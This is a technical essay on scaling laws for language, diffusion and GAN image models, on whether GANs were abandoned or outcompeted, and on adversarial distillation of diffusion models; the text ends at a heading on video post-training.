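Developers with enough data still have to decide whether a larger model is worth its cost. For next-token prediction, they can estimate the benefit in advance with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its compute. Researchers have since fitted similar laws to image transformers and diffusion models, but have done much less of this work on GANs.

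### Power laws for text

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When the model's size was the only bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

N is the number of parameters, excluding those in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The same kind of formula related the loss to the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and to compute, with 0.050. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The loss falls slowly, but the compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten eventually, as the loss approached the entropy of text.

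Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A transformer needs about two per parameter to process a token and about four more to compute the gradient, so training N parameters on D tokens takes

$$C\approx 6ND$$

A developer with a fixed amount of compute C can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 fits this preference for size, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

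### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

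Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to all their results:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. The term with N is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. With the published constants, Chinchilla's loss should be

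$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx 1.69+0.083+0.163\approx 1.94$$

nats per token. The same calculation for Gopher gives 1.99. Gopher loses less from limited size (0.052) but more from limited data (0.251). The difference of about 0.06 nats looks trivial beside the gap in exam scores, so small changes in loss can matter a great deal.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. Their constants give nearly the same total for Chinchilla but divide it differently:

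| Part of the predicted loss (nats per token) | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the text | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Limited model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The corrected figures put Chinchilla closer to the limit than the original ones did, and imply that more data could improve it only about half as much. The correction also removed an inconsistency. The original formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20, which is also what the new fit gives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) then varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its recommendations held up. The paper also summarises work tracing the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to technical choices,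 such as which parameters to count and how to tune the optimiser.

Training on twenty tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given loss, but this ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models far past this ratio because they take less compute to run. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 60,000 per parameter.

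### Scaling laws for images

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict pixels one at a time on about 100 million web images. They split the loss into a fixed part, which estimates the entropy of the images, and a reducible part, which estimates the KL divergence between the data and the model. The reducible part followed a power law in compute:

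| Image size in pixels | Exponent | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.19 | 35% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.16 | 31% |
| 32 × 32 | 0.10 | 21% |

Models with a billion parameters modelled 8-by-8-pixel images almost perfectly. Models of larger images improved more slowly. A power law also held for short video clips, with an exponent of 0.14. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned the image models to classify ImageNet pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had almost levelled off.

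For diffusion, Peebles and Xie compared 12 Diffusion Transformers that differed in network size and patch size. A patch is the small square of the compressed image that becomes one token. Halving its width quadruples the number of tokens, and so at least quadruples the computation, but hardly changes the number of parameters. Image quality, measured by FID, improved when they enlarged the network and also when they only shrank the patches, so quality followed computation more closely than parameter count. Peebles and Xie trained all 12 models with the same settings, without tuning the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), and saw no sudden jumps in the loss.

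They showed a trend but did not fit a formula that could predict the next model. Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, did so for text-to-image models trained on 108 million captioned pictures from LAION. They used budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, found the best model size at each one, and fitted

$$L=2.3943\,C^{-0.0273},\qquad \mathrm{FID}=2.2566\times10^{6}\,C^{-0.234}$$

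"Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers" reports that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 6 per cent but FID by 42 per cent. Its FID values are computed with CLIP's features, so they are not comparable with the usual ones. The paper tests its formulas on a model with 958 million parameters, trained with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 250 times the largest budget used to fit them. The model's loss and FID were both close to the predictions. The best model size grew as C^0.57, where C is compute. This is close to the C^0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for text, which divides extra compute evenly between model size and training data.

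Design still matters as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language transformer's depth and width hardly mattered, but the way a Diffusion Transformer receives the noise level and the class or prompt matters a lot. In Peebles and Xie's tests, one method nearly halved the FID compared with another at almost the same compute. Liang and colleagues got a steeper exponent, −0.0385, by feeding the prompt in through cross-attention instead of adding it to the image tokens. Such exponents apply to a particular model and training method rather than to diffusion models in general.

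Their formula also can't be exactly right, because its loss falls to zero with unlimited compute. Even the ideal denoiser has some error, because its output is an average. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimates this minimum loss separately and fits the power law only to the loss above it, using models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Over a limited range, formulas with and without this minimum can fit almost equally well. Their predictions would differ most for very large models, where a wrong prediction would cost the most money.

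Diffusion models of text also follow scaling laws. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that their optimal size grows faster with compute than published laws predict for next-token models. The largest model used to fit this trend had only 570 million parameters.

### Loss as a guide to investment

A laboratory can usually train its largest model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data beforehand. Scaling laws let it make that choice using smaller training runs. One of the methods behind Chinchilla used runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs to choose a model for a budget nearly 200 times as large. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) gives the same reason for fitting such laws to video models, which are also expensive to train. According to Hoffmann and colleagues,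 the power law of 2020 also led the field to train larger and larger models in the expectation that they would perform better.

Developers can compare language models or denoisers by their loss because the target stays the same. If two language models use the same tokenizer, a developer can test both on the same held-out text, and the one with the lower loss predicts that text better, regardless of its size or when it was trained. A denoiser's loss is also measured against fixed images and known noise.

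A GAN generator's loss depends on the current discriminator, so an investor could learn very little from a chart of that loss against compute. With the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), the discriminator may start by giving every image a probability of ½ of being real, so the generator's loss is ln 2, or 0.69, while its pictures are still random noise. If training succeeds completely, the generator reproduces the data, the best discriminator again gives ½, and the loss is again 0.69. The loss can also rise when the pictures have not changed. If the discriminator improves and lowers its probability for generated images from 0.5 to 0.1, the generator's loss goes from 0.69 to 2.30.

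The Wasserstein GAN was a partial exception, since its critic's loss tracked image quality during training. But a larger critic may find differences that a smaller one misses, so it is risky to compare losses between models of different sizes, as a scaling law requires. GAN developers could instead use FID, which does not depend on the discriminator's current state, though it requires tens of thousands of generated images at every check and has the biases of its feature network. The lack of a useful loss therefore made planning harder but still possible.

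Diffusion's loss is also an imperfect guide to image quality. When DDPM changed how its loss weighted the noise levels, its FID improved greatly but its likelihood bound got slightly worse, so losses with different weights can't be compared. Even with the same objective, quality can improve while the denoising error barely changes. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the optimiser of a 675-million-parameter model, and its FID after 800,000 steps was 1.87 instead of 2.08. When they measured the losses earlier in training, the two versions had similar denoising errors. Most of the advantage in total loss came from a separate loss term, which aligns the network's features with those of a pretrained network. Liang and colleagues' close match between loss and FID may hold only when compute varies and the training method stays the same.

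### Scaling a transformer GAN

The title of the 2021 TransGAN paper said that the model "can scale up". Hyun and colleagues argue that TransGAN and similar models departed too far from the plain transformer, and needed too much careful tuning, to scale easily. Earlier large GANs such as GigaGAN were single models tuned for one task, so they provide little evidence of how quality changes with size. In a study presented at ICML in 2026, Hyun and colleagues built GANs in four sizes, using a method as close as possible to the Diffusion Transformer's. The generator and discriminator are both transformers and work in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They are trained with R3GAN's relativistic adversarial loss and an approximate version of its two gradient penalties.

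Simply enlarging the model did not work. With the same settings, larger versions often diverged, which Hyun and colleagues explain with a single layer that computes f(x) = w·x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output and η is the learning rate, one update changes w to w − ηgx. The output for the same x then changes by

$$-\eta g\lVert x\rVert^2\approx-\eta g\,C$$

Here C is the width, the number of values in x. The approximation holds because the network normalises each value to have a variance of about 1, so their squares add up to about C. A layer three times as wide therefore changes its output three times as much per step, and in a GAN the other network has to keep up with that change. Dividing the learning rate by the same factor keeps the change constant:

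| Model | Layers | Width | Generator parameters | Learning rate | FID after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 384 | 29 million | 0.00040 | 15.24 |
| Base | 12 | 768 | 117 million | 0.00020 | 9.53 |
| Large | 24 | 1,024 | 409 million | 0.00015 | 4.60 |
| Extra large | 28 | 1,152 | 602 million | 0.00013 | 4.02 |

Hyun and colleagues found that the Base model diverged when trained at the Small model's learning rate, with an FID on 5,000 images of 56.7 instead of 15.6. The Small model only learned more slowly at the Base model's rate, with an FID of 26.4 instead of 22.1.

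Diffusion models can have this problem too, although Peebles and Xie avoided it. When Hu and colleagues ran a standard optimiser at four times the usual learning rate, training broke down after about 219,000 steps. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* says the resources needed to tune such settings limit large diffusion models, and adapts a method for transferring the settings from small models. The GANs seem to have been more sensitive to the learning rate, since the Base model failed at only twice its proper rate.

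The other problem was that the generator's early layers contributed so little that removing one hardly changed the picture. A diffusion model has to produce a useful prediction at every noise level, but a GAN's discriminator normally scores only the finished image, so the last few layers can produce most of it. Hyun and colleagues made the generator produce four pictures at evenly spaced depths, and added noise to the first three before passing all four to the discriminator. The first kept an eighth of its signal strength, the second a quarter and the third a half. The discriminator compared them with a real photograph at the same four noise levels.

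Heavy noise hides fine detail, so the early layers only had to get the overall layout right, and later layers added the rest. Supervising the layers this way lowered FID throughout training. Shrinking the intermediate images instead of adding noise gave worse results than no intermediate supervision. Adding noise brings part of diffusion's training into a GAN, although the loss is still adversarial.

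With both changes, larger models had lower FIDs through most of training. Enlarging only the discriminator helped more than enlarging only the generator, which depends on the discriminator's feedback. The largest GAN, which generates an image in one pass, reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 epochs. MeanFlow, a one-step relative of diffusion, had 3.43 after 240 epochs, and the Diffusion Transformer had 2.27 after about 1,400. However, an epoch takes more compute for a GAN, because every step trains two networks. On the same graphics card, the Diffusion Transformer took 15.3 seconds to make a picture, while the GAN took 0.08 seconds.

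The comparison with the Diffusion Transformer favours the GAN, because the GAN was trained with an extra loss that made its discriminator's features for real photographs resemble those of DINOv2, a pretrained network. A diffusion transformer of similar size that also aligned its features with a pretrained network reached an FID of 1.42, though it needed 500 passes per picture. Using DINOv2 lowered the GAN's FID more than a fourfold increase in the generator's size did. After 10 epochs, the Small model's FID on 5,000 images was 51.4 without DINOv2 and 30.1 with it, while the Base model scored 35.7 without it. Size therefore still helped without DINOv2, but Hyun and colleagues report this comparison only for the two smallest models.

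FID's bias towards ImageNet features is less of a concern for the new GAN than for StyleGAN-XL, because DINOv2 was trained without labels. With CLIP's features, the new GAN's images were closer to the real ones, at a distance of 1.86 compared with 2.62 for StyleGAN-XL. The new GAN's recall was also higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.53.

The scaling study used only ImageNet. In small tests on other datasets, a Base-sized GAN trained on unlabelled faces had an FID of 9.74, compared with 10.49 for a Diffusion Transformer the same size as the GAN's generator and with the same amount of training data. A text-to-image version trained on COCO reached 7.98, slightly better than LAFITE's 8.12 but worse than the 5.48 of the best diffusion model in the comparison. Neither test varied the model's size, and nobody has shown that the recipe scales on hundreds of millions of captioned web images.

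Hyun and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which FID falls as compute to the power of −0.456. They fitted it to only four points, one per model, and trained the largest model for twice as many epochs as the others. Judging by the fitted curve, the points span only about a 36-fold range of compute. Liang and colleagues fitted their power law over a 60-fold range and then used it to predict the result of a run 250 times larger, but no one has yet tested the GAN formula this way.

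## Were GANs beaten or abandoned?

By 2022, developers were training diffusion models on billions of captioned images, but nobody had followed BigGAN with a GAN on that scale. Late that year, the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* that this was largely an accident. Branwen found little evidence that GANs are unstable or scale badly, which was the usual explanation.

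Dhariwal and Nichol cited papers from 2016 and 2018 to support the claim that GANs are hard to train. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein wrote that training a GAN on a dataset as varied as DALL-E's "would have been extremely challenging", which was a prediction rather than a report of a failed attempt. Branwen asked researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had diverged, published or not, and received none. No scaling law existed for any GAN, and only a modest one existed for diffusion, so nobody had shown that GANs scaled worse.

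Branwen's explanation is that the few people interested in large GANs moved on or ran into minor obstacles, while the people who later had the compute preferred other methods. Andrew Brock, BigGAN's lead author, told Branwen that BigGAN had not run into problems. Brock had simply become more interested in other work on network architecture.

### BigGAN on ImageNet and JFT-300M

Branwen's best evidence comes from the paper that introduced BigGAN, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018). It reports repeated collapses on ImageNet but stable training on a much larger dataset.

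Brock and colleagues began with an earlier ImageNet GAN and enlarged it. Using eight times as many images per batch raised the Inception score by 46 per cent, and making every layer 50 per cent wider raised it by another 21 per cent. But the larger models also collapsed sooner:

| Images per batch | Width setting | BigGAN's other design changes | Iterations before collapse | FID at 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
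| 1,024 | 64 | No | No collapse in 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
| 2,048 | 64 | No | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| 2,048 | 96 | No | 295,000 | 9.54 |
| 2,048 | 64 | Yes | 371,000 | 10.48 |
| 2,048 | 96 | Yes | 165,000 | 8.51 |

In a collapse, image quality went from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations. The team scored each model as it was just before the collapse. They also tried to rescue models by going back 10,000 or 20,000 iterations and changing the settings. Lowering the generator's learning rate could delay the collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images then stopped improving.

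The R₁ gradient penalty prevented collapse but made the Inception score much worse. At its recommended strength, it lowered the score by 45 per cent, and even the weakest setting that prevented collapse lowered it by 20 per cent. R3GAN later got good results with this penalty, so the loss was not inherent to GANs. Branwen calls BigGAN's instability tame because the model still produced good images fairly reliably. That is true of the published images, but collapse limited how long a developer could keep improving a model through further training.

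The results on JFT-300M, Google's internal image collection, were very different. Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on 292 million of its images, with labels from 8,500 categories. These models stayed stable for "many hundreds of thousands of iterations", without the heavy regularisation that ImageNet had required. Larger models were also better. Raising the width setting from 64 to 96 and then to 128 lowered FID from 23.48 to 18.84 and then to 13.75, whereas the step to 128 had brought no benefit on ImageNet. The largest model had 356 million parameters and was still well short of real photographs, which scored 1.94 on the same scale. (These FIDs use a classifier trained on JFT-300M, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet figures.)

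Branwen concludes that GANs become unstable when the model and dataset are too small, which allows memorisation. Results in the BigGAN paper support the claim about dataset size. On ImageNet, BigGAN's discriminators classified more than 98 per cent of training images correctly but only 50 to 55 per cent of unseen ones, no better than guessing. Counting one batch per iteration, the model that collapsed after 165,000 iterations had made about 260 passes through ImageNet. On JFT-300M, 500,000 iterations would be only about 3.5 passes, which leaves much less opportunity to memorise.

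The paper contradicts the claim about model size, since wider models collapsed sooner on ImageNet. Memorisation can't be the whole cause, because the discriminators in that test had memorised the training set without collapsing. Brock and colleagues were more cautious than Branwen, and wrote only that larger datasets "may partially alleviate" the instability.

### The Tensorfork runs

Branwen also describes experiments from 2020 by Tensorfork, an informal group that included Branwen and the programmer Shawn Presser. The group combined ImageNet, StyleGAN's face photographs, anime drawings, portraits and a collection called YFCC100M into a dataset of about 110 million images. They then trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on all of it without labels, and called these experiments "chaos runs".

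Both models stayed stable, but neither produced good pictures. StyleGAN2 made mostly vague blobs, which Branwen blames on the strong regularisation that helps it with faces. BigGAN improved steadily, but it was far from fully trained when the group stopped, and a bug had given some of its scaling parameters the wrong starting values.

These runs are weaker evidence than the JFT-300M results. On ImageNet, BigGAN collapsed only after it had learned to make good images, so a model that was still making poor ones may not have reached the stage where collapse is likely. Branwen also gives no scores or iteration counts to compare with BigGAN's collapses.

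### GANs with a billion parameters

In 2023, two teams trained GANs with about a billion parameters to generate images from text prompts. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these models, GigaGAN. Adobe researchers and their colleagues trained it on image-text pairs from two web collections, one of which was the English part of LAION-5B.

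When Kang and colleagues enlarged a text-conditioned StyleGAN2 to 5.7 times its size, its FID worsened from 29.91 to 34.07. Adding ordinary attention layers often made training collapse. The team suspected that small changes in the input to these layers could cause very large changes in their output, so they replaced the usual attention score with one based on the distance between two vectors.

They made several other changes:

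- The generator uses the prompt to choose a mixture of convolution filters, instead of applying the same filters to every picture.
- The discriminator also trains on pictures paired with the wrong captions, which it must reject. Without this, it tended to ignore the text early in training.
- The discriminator judges the picture at several resolutions, because the generator's early layers had become almost inactive.
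- An extra loss uses CLIP to reward pictures that match their captions.

These changes, along with more layers and a second discriminator built on CLIP, lowered FID to 13.67, and a larger model trained for longer reached 9.18. GANs could therefore scale much further than BigGAN had, but only after extensive redesign. Diffusion models had also needed architectural work before they beat BigGAN, so needing a redesign does not by itself count against GANs.

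The second team, Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023), built StyleGAN-T. In their first design, making the generator much deeper caused mode collapse early in training. They solved this by initially multiplying the output of many new layers by 0.00001, so the layers took effect gradually. After that, they saw no instability as they enlarged the model. They trained it on 250 million image-text pairs with about a quarter of Stable Diffusion's compute.

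| Model | Type | Parameters | FID on COCO | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-T | GAN | 1.0 billion | 13.90 | 0.10 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 1.0 billion | 9.09 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.9 billion | 9.62 | 2.9 |
| DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | 5.5 billion | 10.39 | Not reported |
| Imagen | Diffusion | 3.0 billion | 7.27 | 9.1 |

The table gives scores at 256 by 256 pixels, where StyleGAN-T was clearly behind. At 64 by 64 pixels, its FID was 7.30, slightly better than the 7.40 of GLIDE, the best diffusion model in that comparison. Sauer and colleagues blamed the weaker result at 256 by 256 on the layers that add resolution, which had received only about 11 per cent of the training time. They left open whether larger layers or longer training would close the gap.

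GigaGAN had a better (lower) FID than Stable Diffusion, used about three quarters as much training compute and generated images about 22 times faster. But Kang and colleagues, who built it, wrote that its images were less realistic than DALL-E 2's and matched prompts less well, and that its low FID might be a quirk of the test. Because FID is biased towards GANs, their assessment is more convincing than the score.

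Kang and colleagues trained a version of GigaGAN on ImageNet for a more controlled comparison. Its FID of 3.45 was slightly better than latent diffusion's 3.60 but worse than the Diffusion Transformer's 2.27. Its recall was 0.61, close to the 0.62 they measured for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model, so GigaGAN was faster without much loss of variety. On the text-to-image task, they saw no sign that quality was levelling off as the model grew.

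### A matched test on super-resolution

None of these comparisons separates the training method from differences in model size, data and tuning. Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024) removed most of those differences in *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, which studies the task of enlarging a picture and filling in plausible detail. Researchers usually test new diffusion upscalers against Real-ESRGAN, a GAN with only 17 million parameters, so diffusion's apparent lead could come from scale.

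Kuznedelev and colleagues gave both methods almost the same U-Net, with 614 million parameters for the GAN's generator and 631 million for the diffusion model. Both trained on the same 17 million high-quality pictures with the same batch size. The team stopped training when human judges could see no improvement in three successive comparisons. They then tested both models on 244 pictures, enlarging each from 256 to 1,024 pixels wide:

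| Measure | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Share of human preferences | 91% | 9% |
| Seconds per picture | 0.24 | 3.20 |

LPIPS uses a pretrained network's features to measure how different the enlarged picture looks from the original. Diffusion did slightly better on PSNR, which measures accuracy pixel by pixel, but people overwhelmingly preferred the GAN.

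The GAN also trained much faster. Its first training stage levelled off after about 40,000 steps and its adversarial stage converged quickly, while the diffusion model needed up to 620,000 steps. Each adversarial step also trains the discriminator, so the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in steps. Kuznedelev and colleagues had no difficulty keeping the GAN stable without a gradient penalty, although its discriminator used spectral normalisation.

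However, this GAN also used a reconstruction loss, which an ordinary GAN lacks. In the first stage, the generator trained only on this loss, the average absolute difference between its output and the correct high-resolution picture. The team considered this stage essential because adversarial training from scratch produced visible flaws. In the adversarial stage, they kept the reconstruction loss and gave it the same weight as the adversarial loss. The generator therefore had a correct answer for each input, which removes one of the main difficulties of GAN training. The adversarial loss still made a large difference, since judges preferred the finished GAN to the reconstruction-only version about 95 per cent of the time.

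A model also has much less to invent in super-resolution than in text-to-image generation. The small picture supplies 196,608 colour values, one for every 16 in the output, and fixes the objects, colours and layout, most of which a prompt such as "a dog on a beach" leaves open. An upscaler needs only one convincing answer for each input, so the test could not show whether the GAN would produce a good variety of dogs and beaches. Kuznedelev and colleagues suspected that mode collapse could become a problem for GANs on tasks that call for varied outputs.

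Their second experiment partly supports this concern. They damaged the small pictures to imitate low-quality photographs, so the models had more to guess. Judges still preferred the GAN to the matched diffusion model, but by 66 per cent to 34. Judges preferred two other diffusion systems, SUPIR and DiffBIR, to the GAN about 70 per cent of the time. Those systems build on large pretrained image generators, and SUPIR has nearly 18 billion parameters in all, so this comparison was not matched. Their lead may come more from pretraining on many kinds of picture than from denoising.

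### The missing text-to-image test

No published experiment appears to train a GAN and a diffusion model on the same web-scale collection of captioned images with matched architecture and compute. Kang and colleagues explained in 2023 that most large text-to-image models were not public and that training a new one for comparison would be too expensive. *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024) avoided the problem by training a GAN to copy a finished diffusion model, and it describes training text-to-image GANs on large, varied datasets as "still challenging, despite recent advances".

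The nearest recent comparison is *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026). It tests eight image generators with matched guidance and numbers of steps, but none is a GAN and their training data differ. Its results add to the evidence against relying on FID. Improved MeanFlow, a one-step model trained on ImageNet, had an FID of 3.85 against ImageNet's validation photographs, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a text-to-image model, had a worse FID of 20.14 with 25 steps. Yet Improved MeanFlow's pictures had visible distortions in faces and fine details, and Stable Diffusion had the higher PickScore, an automated estimate of human preference, by 22.04 to 20.13.

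The benchmark also weakens the practical case for reviving GANs. In 2022, Branwen listed fast sampling first among GANs' advantages. Three of the eight models in the benchmark learn to generate an image in one step without a discriminator, so developers who want speed now have other options.

Branwen was right that GANs could train on far larger and more varied datasets than most researchers assumed. StyleGAN-T and GigaGAN showed this within a year, and the transformer GANs of Hyun and colleagues have since become competitive with diffusion on ImageNet. The stronger claim, that instability disappears with scale, has not held up as well. To stay stable, GigaGAN needed special attention layers even with hundreds of millions of training images, and Hyun and colleagues' larger GANs needed lower learning rates. More data seems to help, but larger models bring new problems.

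Branwen's complaint about the thin evidence for diffusion's scaling is out of date. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained text-to-image diffusion models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs and found that they scale as predictably as language models. The compute-optimal ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the ratio for text. Measures of image quality also improved predictably with more compute. The closest equivalent for GANs is Hyun and colleagues' four-point curve on ImageNet. A developer planning an expensive training run therefore has a much better reason to choose diffusion than in 2022, although this is partly because researchers made these measurements for diffusion and not for GANs.

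The historical claim, that GANs lost through fashion and chance, is harder to test. Brock's change of interests is one example, but it doesn't explain why so few others took up the work. Goodfellow gives a simpler explanation in an interview with Bauman, *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025). When Goodfellow first proposed GANs in 2014, fellow students objected that training one neural network was hard enough without training a second inside the same loop. He told Bauman that this was "a fair objection" and a large part of why GANs are no longer the state of the art, since later methods worked without the extra complexity. If he is right, researchers had a good reason to switch, even if enough effort could have made large GANs work. His explanation fits the evidence better than pure chance does, because both billion-parameter GANs needed substantial redesign to train well, while diffusion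 already offered a fixed target and a stable loss.

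## Why do newer generators use adversarial training after pretraining?

Many developers now add a discriminator after pretraining a diffusion model, although diffusion became popular partly because it doesn't need one. Networks can learn what images look like through denoising, which is a stable way to train. But minimising squared error favours averaged predictions, so the finished model needs many steps to make a sharp picture and may still lack fine texture. Adversarial training can reduce both problems, and it is easier to run on a generator that already makes recognisable images.

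### Sharper decoders

Many latent diffusion systems already contain a network trained partly as a GAN: the autoencoder. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* that developers usually train it with a perceptual loss and a discriminator that judges small patches of the picture. Without these, the decoder tends to produce blurry images, because the compressed code doesn't fix the position of every hair and averaging the possibilities gives the lowest squared error. A discriminator can learn to reject these blurred averages.

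This is a mild form of adversarial training, because the decoder is also trained to reproduce a correct picture for each code. The diffusion model still trains with the ordinary denoising loss.

### Adversarial diffusion distillation

Averaging also makes diffusion slow, since a single pass from pure noise gives only a blurred mean. Developers can shorten sampling by distillation, in which a few-step student learns from a many-step teacher. The simplest method trains the student to reproduce the teacher's final image from the same noise, using squared error. But the student can't copy exactly in one or two passes what the teacher computes in 50, so its output blends several possible images. *NitroFusion* (2024) cites the resulting blur as the reason for adding a GAN loss.

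*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) combined a discriminator with guidance from the teacher. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) describes the version for SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models. Training works as follows:

1. Make the student a copy of the pretrained SDXL, and keep another copy frozen as the teacher.
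2. Let the student turn a noisy input into a clean image in one pass.
3. Score that image with a discriminator, which consists of a frozen DINOv2 network and small trainable heads attached to several of its layers.
4. Add noise to the student's image, let the teacher remove it, and penalise the student for the difference between the two pictures.
5. Update the student on a weighted sum of the two losses, and update the heads to separate its images from real ones.

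The discriminator uses the hinge loss:

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}\max(0,\,1-D(x))+\mathbb{E}\max(0,\,1+D(G(z))),\qquad L_G=-\mathbb{E}\,D(G(z))$$

"Adversarial Diffusion Distillation" describes a method that cuts sampling from more than 50 steps to between one and four, and reports that its four-step student model outperformed SDXL itself. During training, a real image that scores above 1, or a generated one that scores below −1, adds nothing to the discriminator's loss, so more extreme scores don't lower the loss further.

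*SDXL-Lightning* (2024) reports that training with DINOv2 takes a lot of computing resources at high resolution, which probably explains why the released model, SDXL-Turbo, is limited to 512 pixels. It also notes that an adversarial loss alone doesn't make the student follow the teacher's path from noise to image, so the student isn't forced to cover the full range of images. SDXL-Lightning instead builds its discriminator from the diffusion model's own encoder. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), this discriminator also receives the noisy input that the student started from. It can therefore penalise a good image paired with the wrong noise, whereas an ordinary GAN doesn't constrain which noise produces which image. A final fine-tuning stage removes this extra input.

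### Distribution matching distillation

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) compares the student's images with the target distribution as a group. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DMAD*, explain the method. The student generates an image, and the program adds noise to it. The frozen teacher then estimates the score for the target distribution, while a second diffusion network, the critic, estimates it for the student's distribution. The critic has to keep training on the student's latest output. The student's update follows the difference between the two scores, which the earlier formula for the score turns into a difference between two denoised images:

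$$s_{\text{target}}(x)-s_{\text{student}}(x)=\frac{D_{\text{teacher}}(x;\sigma)-D_{\text{critic}}(x;\sigma)}{\sigma^2}$$

The teacher's term pulls images towards likely regions, and the critic's term pushes them away from regions that the student already fills too often.

An ideal discriminator would give the same update. Suppose the noisy target data and the student's noisy outputs form bell curves with means 3 and 1, both with variance 1. The scores are 3 − x and 1 − x, so their difference is 2 everywhere, and every output should move to the right. The ideal discriminator's logit is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, which is 2x − 4 here, so its slope is also 2. Yu and colleagues prove the general result, and *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) also describes adversarial distillation as an implicit estimate of the score difference. DMD minimises the reverse KL divergence,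 which penalises missing variety only lightly, so it can lose coverage too.

The critic can lag behind the student. DMD2, from *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), updates the critic five times for each student update and adds a discriminator that trains on real images. Distilling SDXL this way used 500,000 real images and took about 60 hours on 64 A100 chips. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, DMD's one-pass student had an FID of 2.62 and DMD2's had 1.51, or 1.28 after longer training. The teacher's best score was 1.36, which took 511 passes. Real images let a student improve on its teacher, although DMD2 also changed other parts of the method.

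Yu and colleagues removed the critic and trained two discriminator heads, one to separate the student's images from the teacher's and one to separate them from real images. They compared students of SDXL on 10,000 COCO captions:

| Student | FID, one pass | FID, four passes |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 24.57 | 23.19 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 23.92 | 24.46 |
| DMD2 | 19.01 | 19.32 |
| DMAD | 16.11 | 14.47 |

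Without the head for real images, DMAD's four-pass FID rose to 21.37. DMAD achieved its best ImageNet FID, 1.04, with a discriminator that used pretrained classification features. FID is biased towards such features, which may have improved the score.

### Adversarial post-training for video

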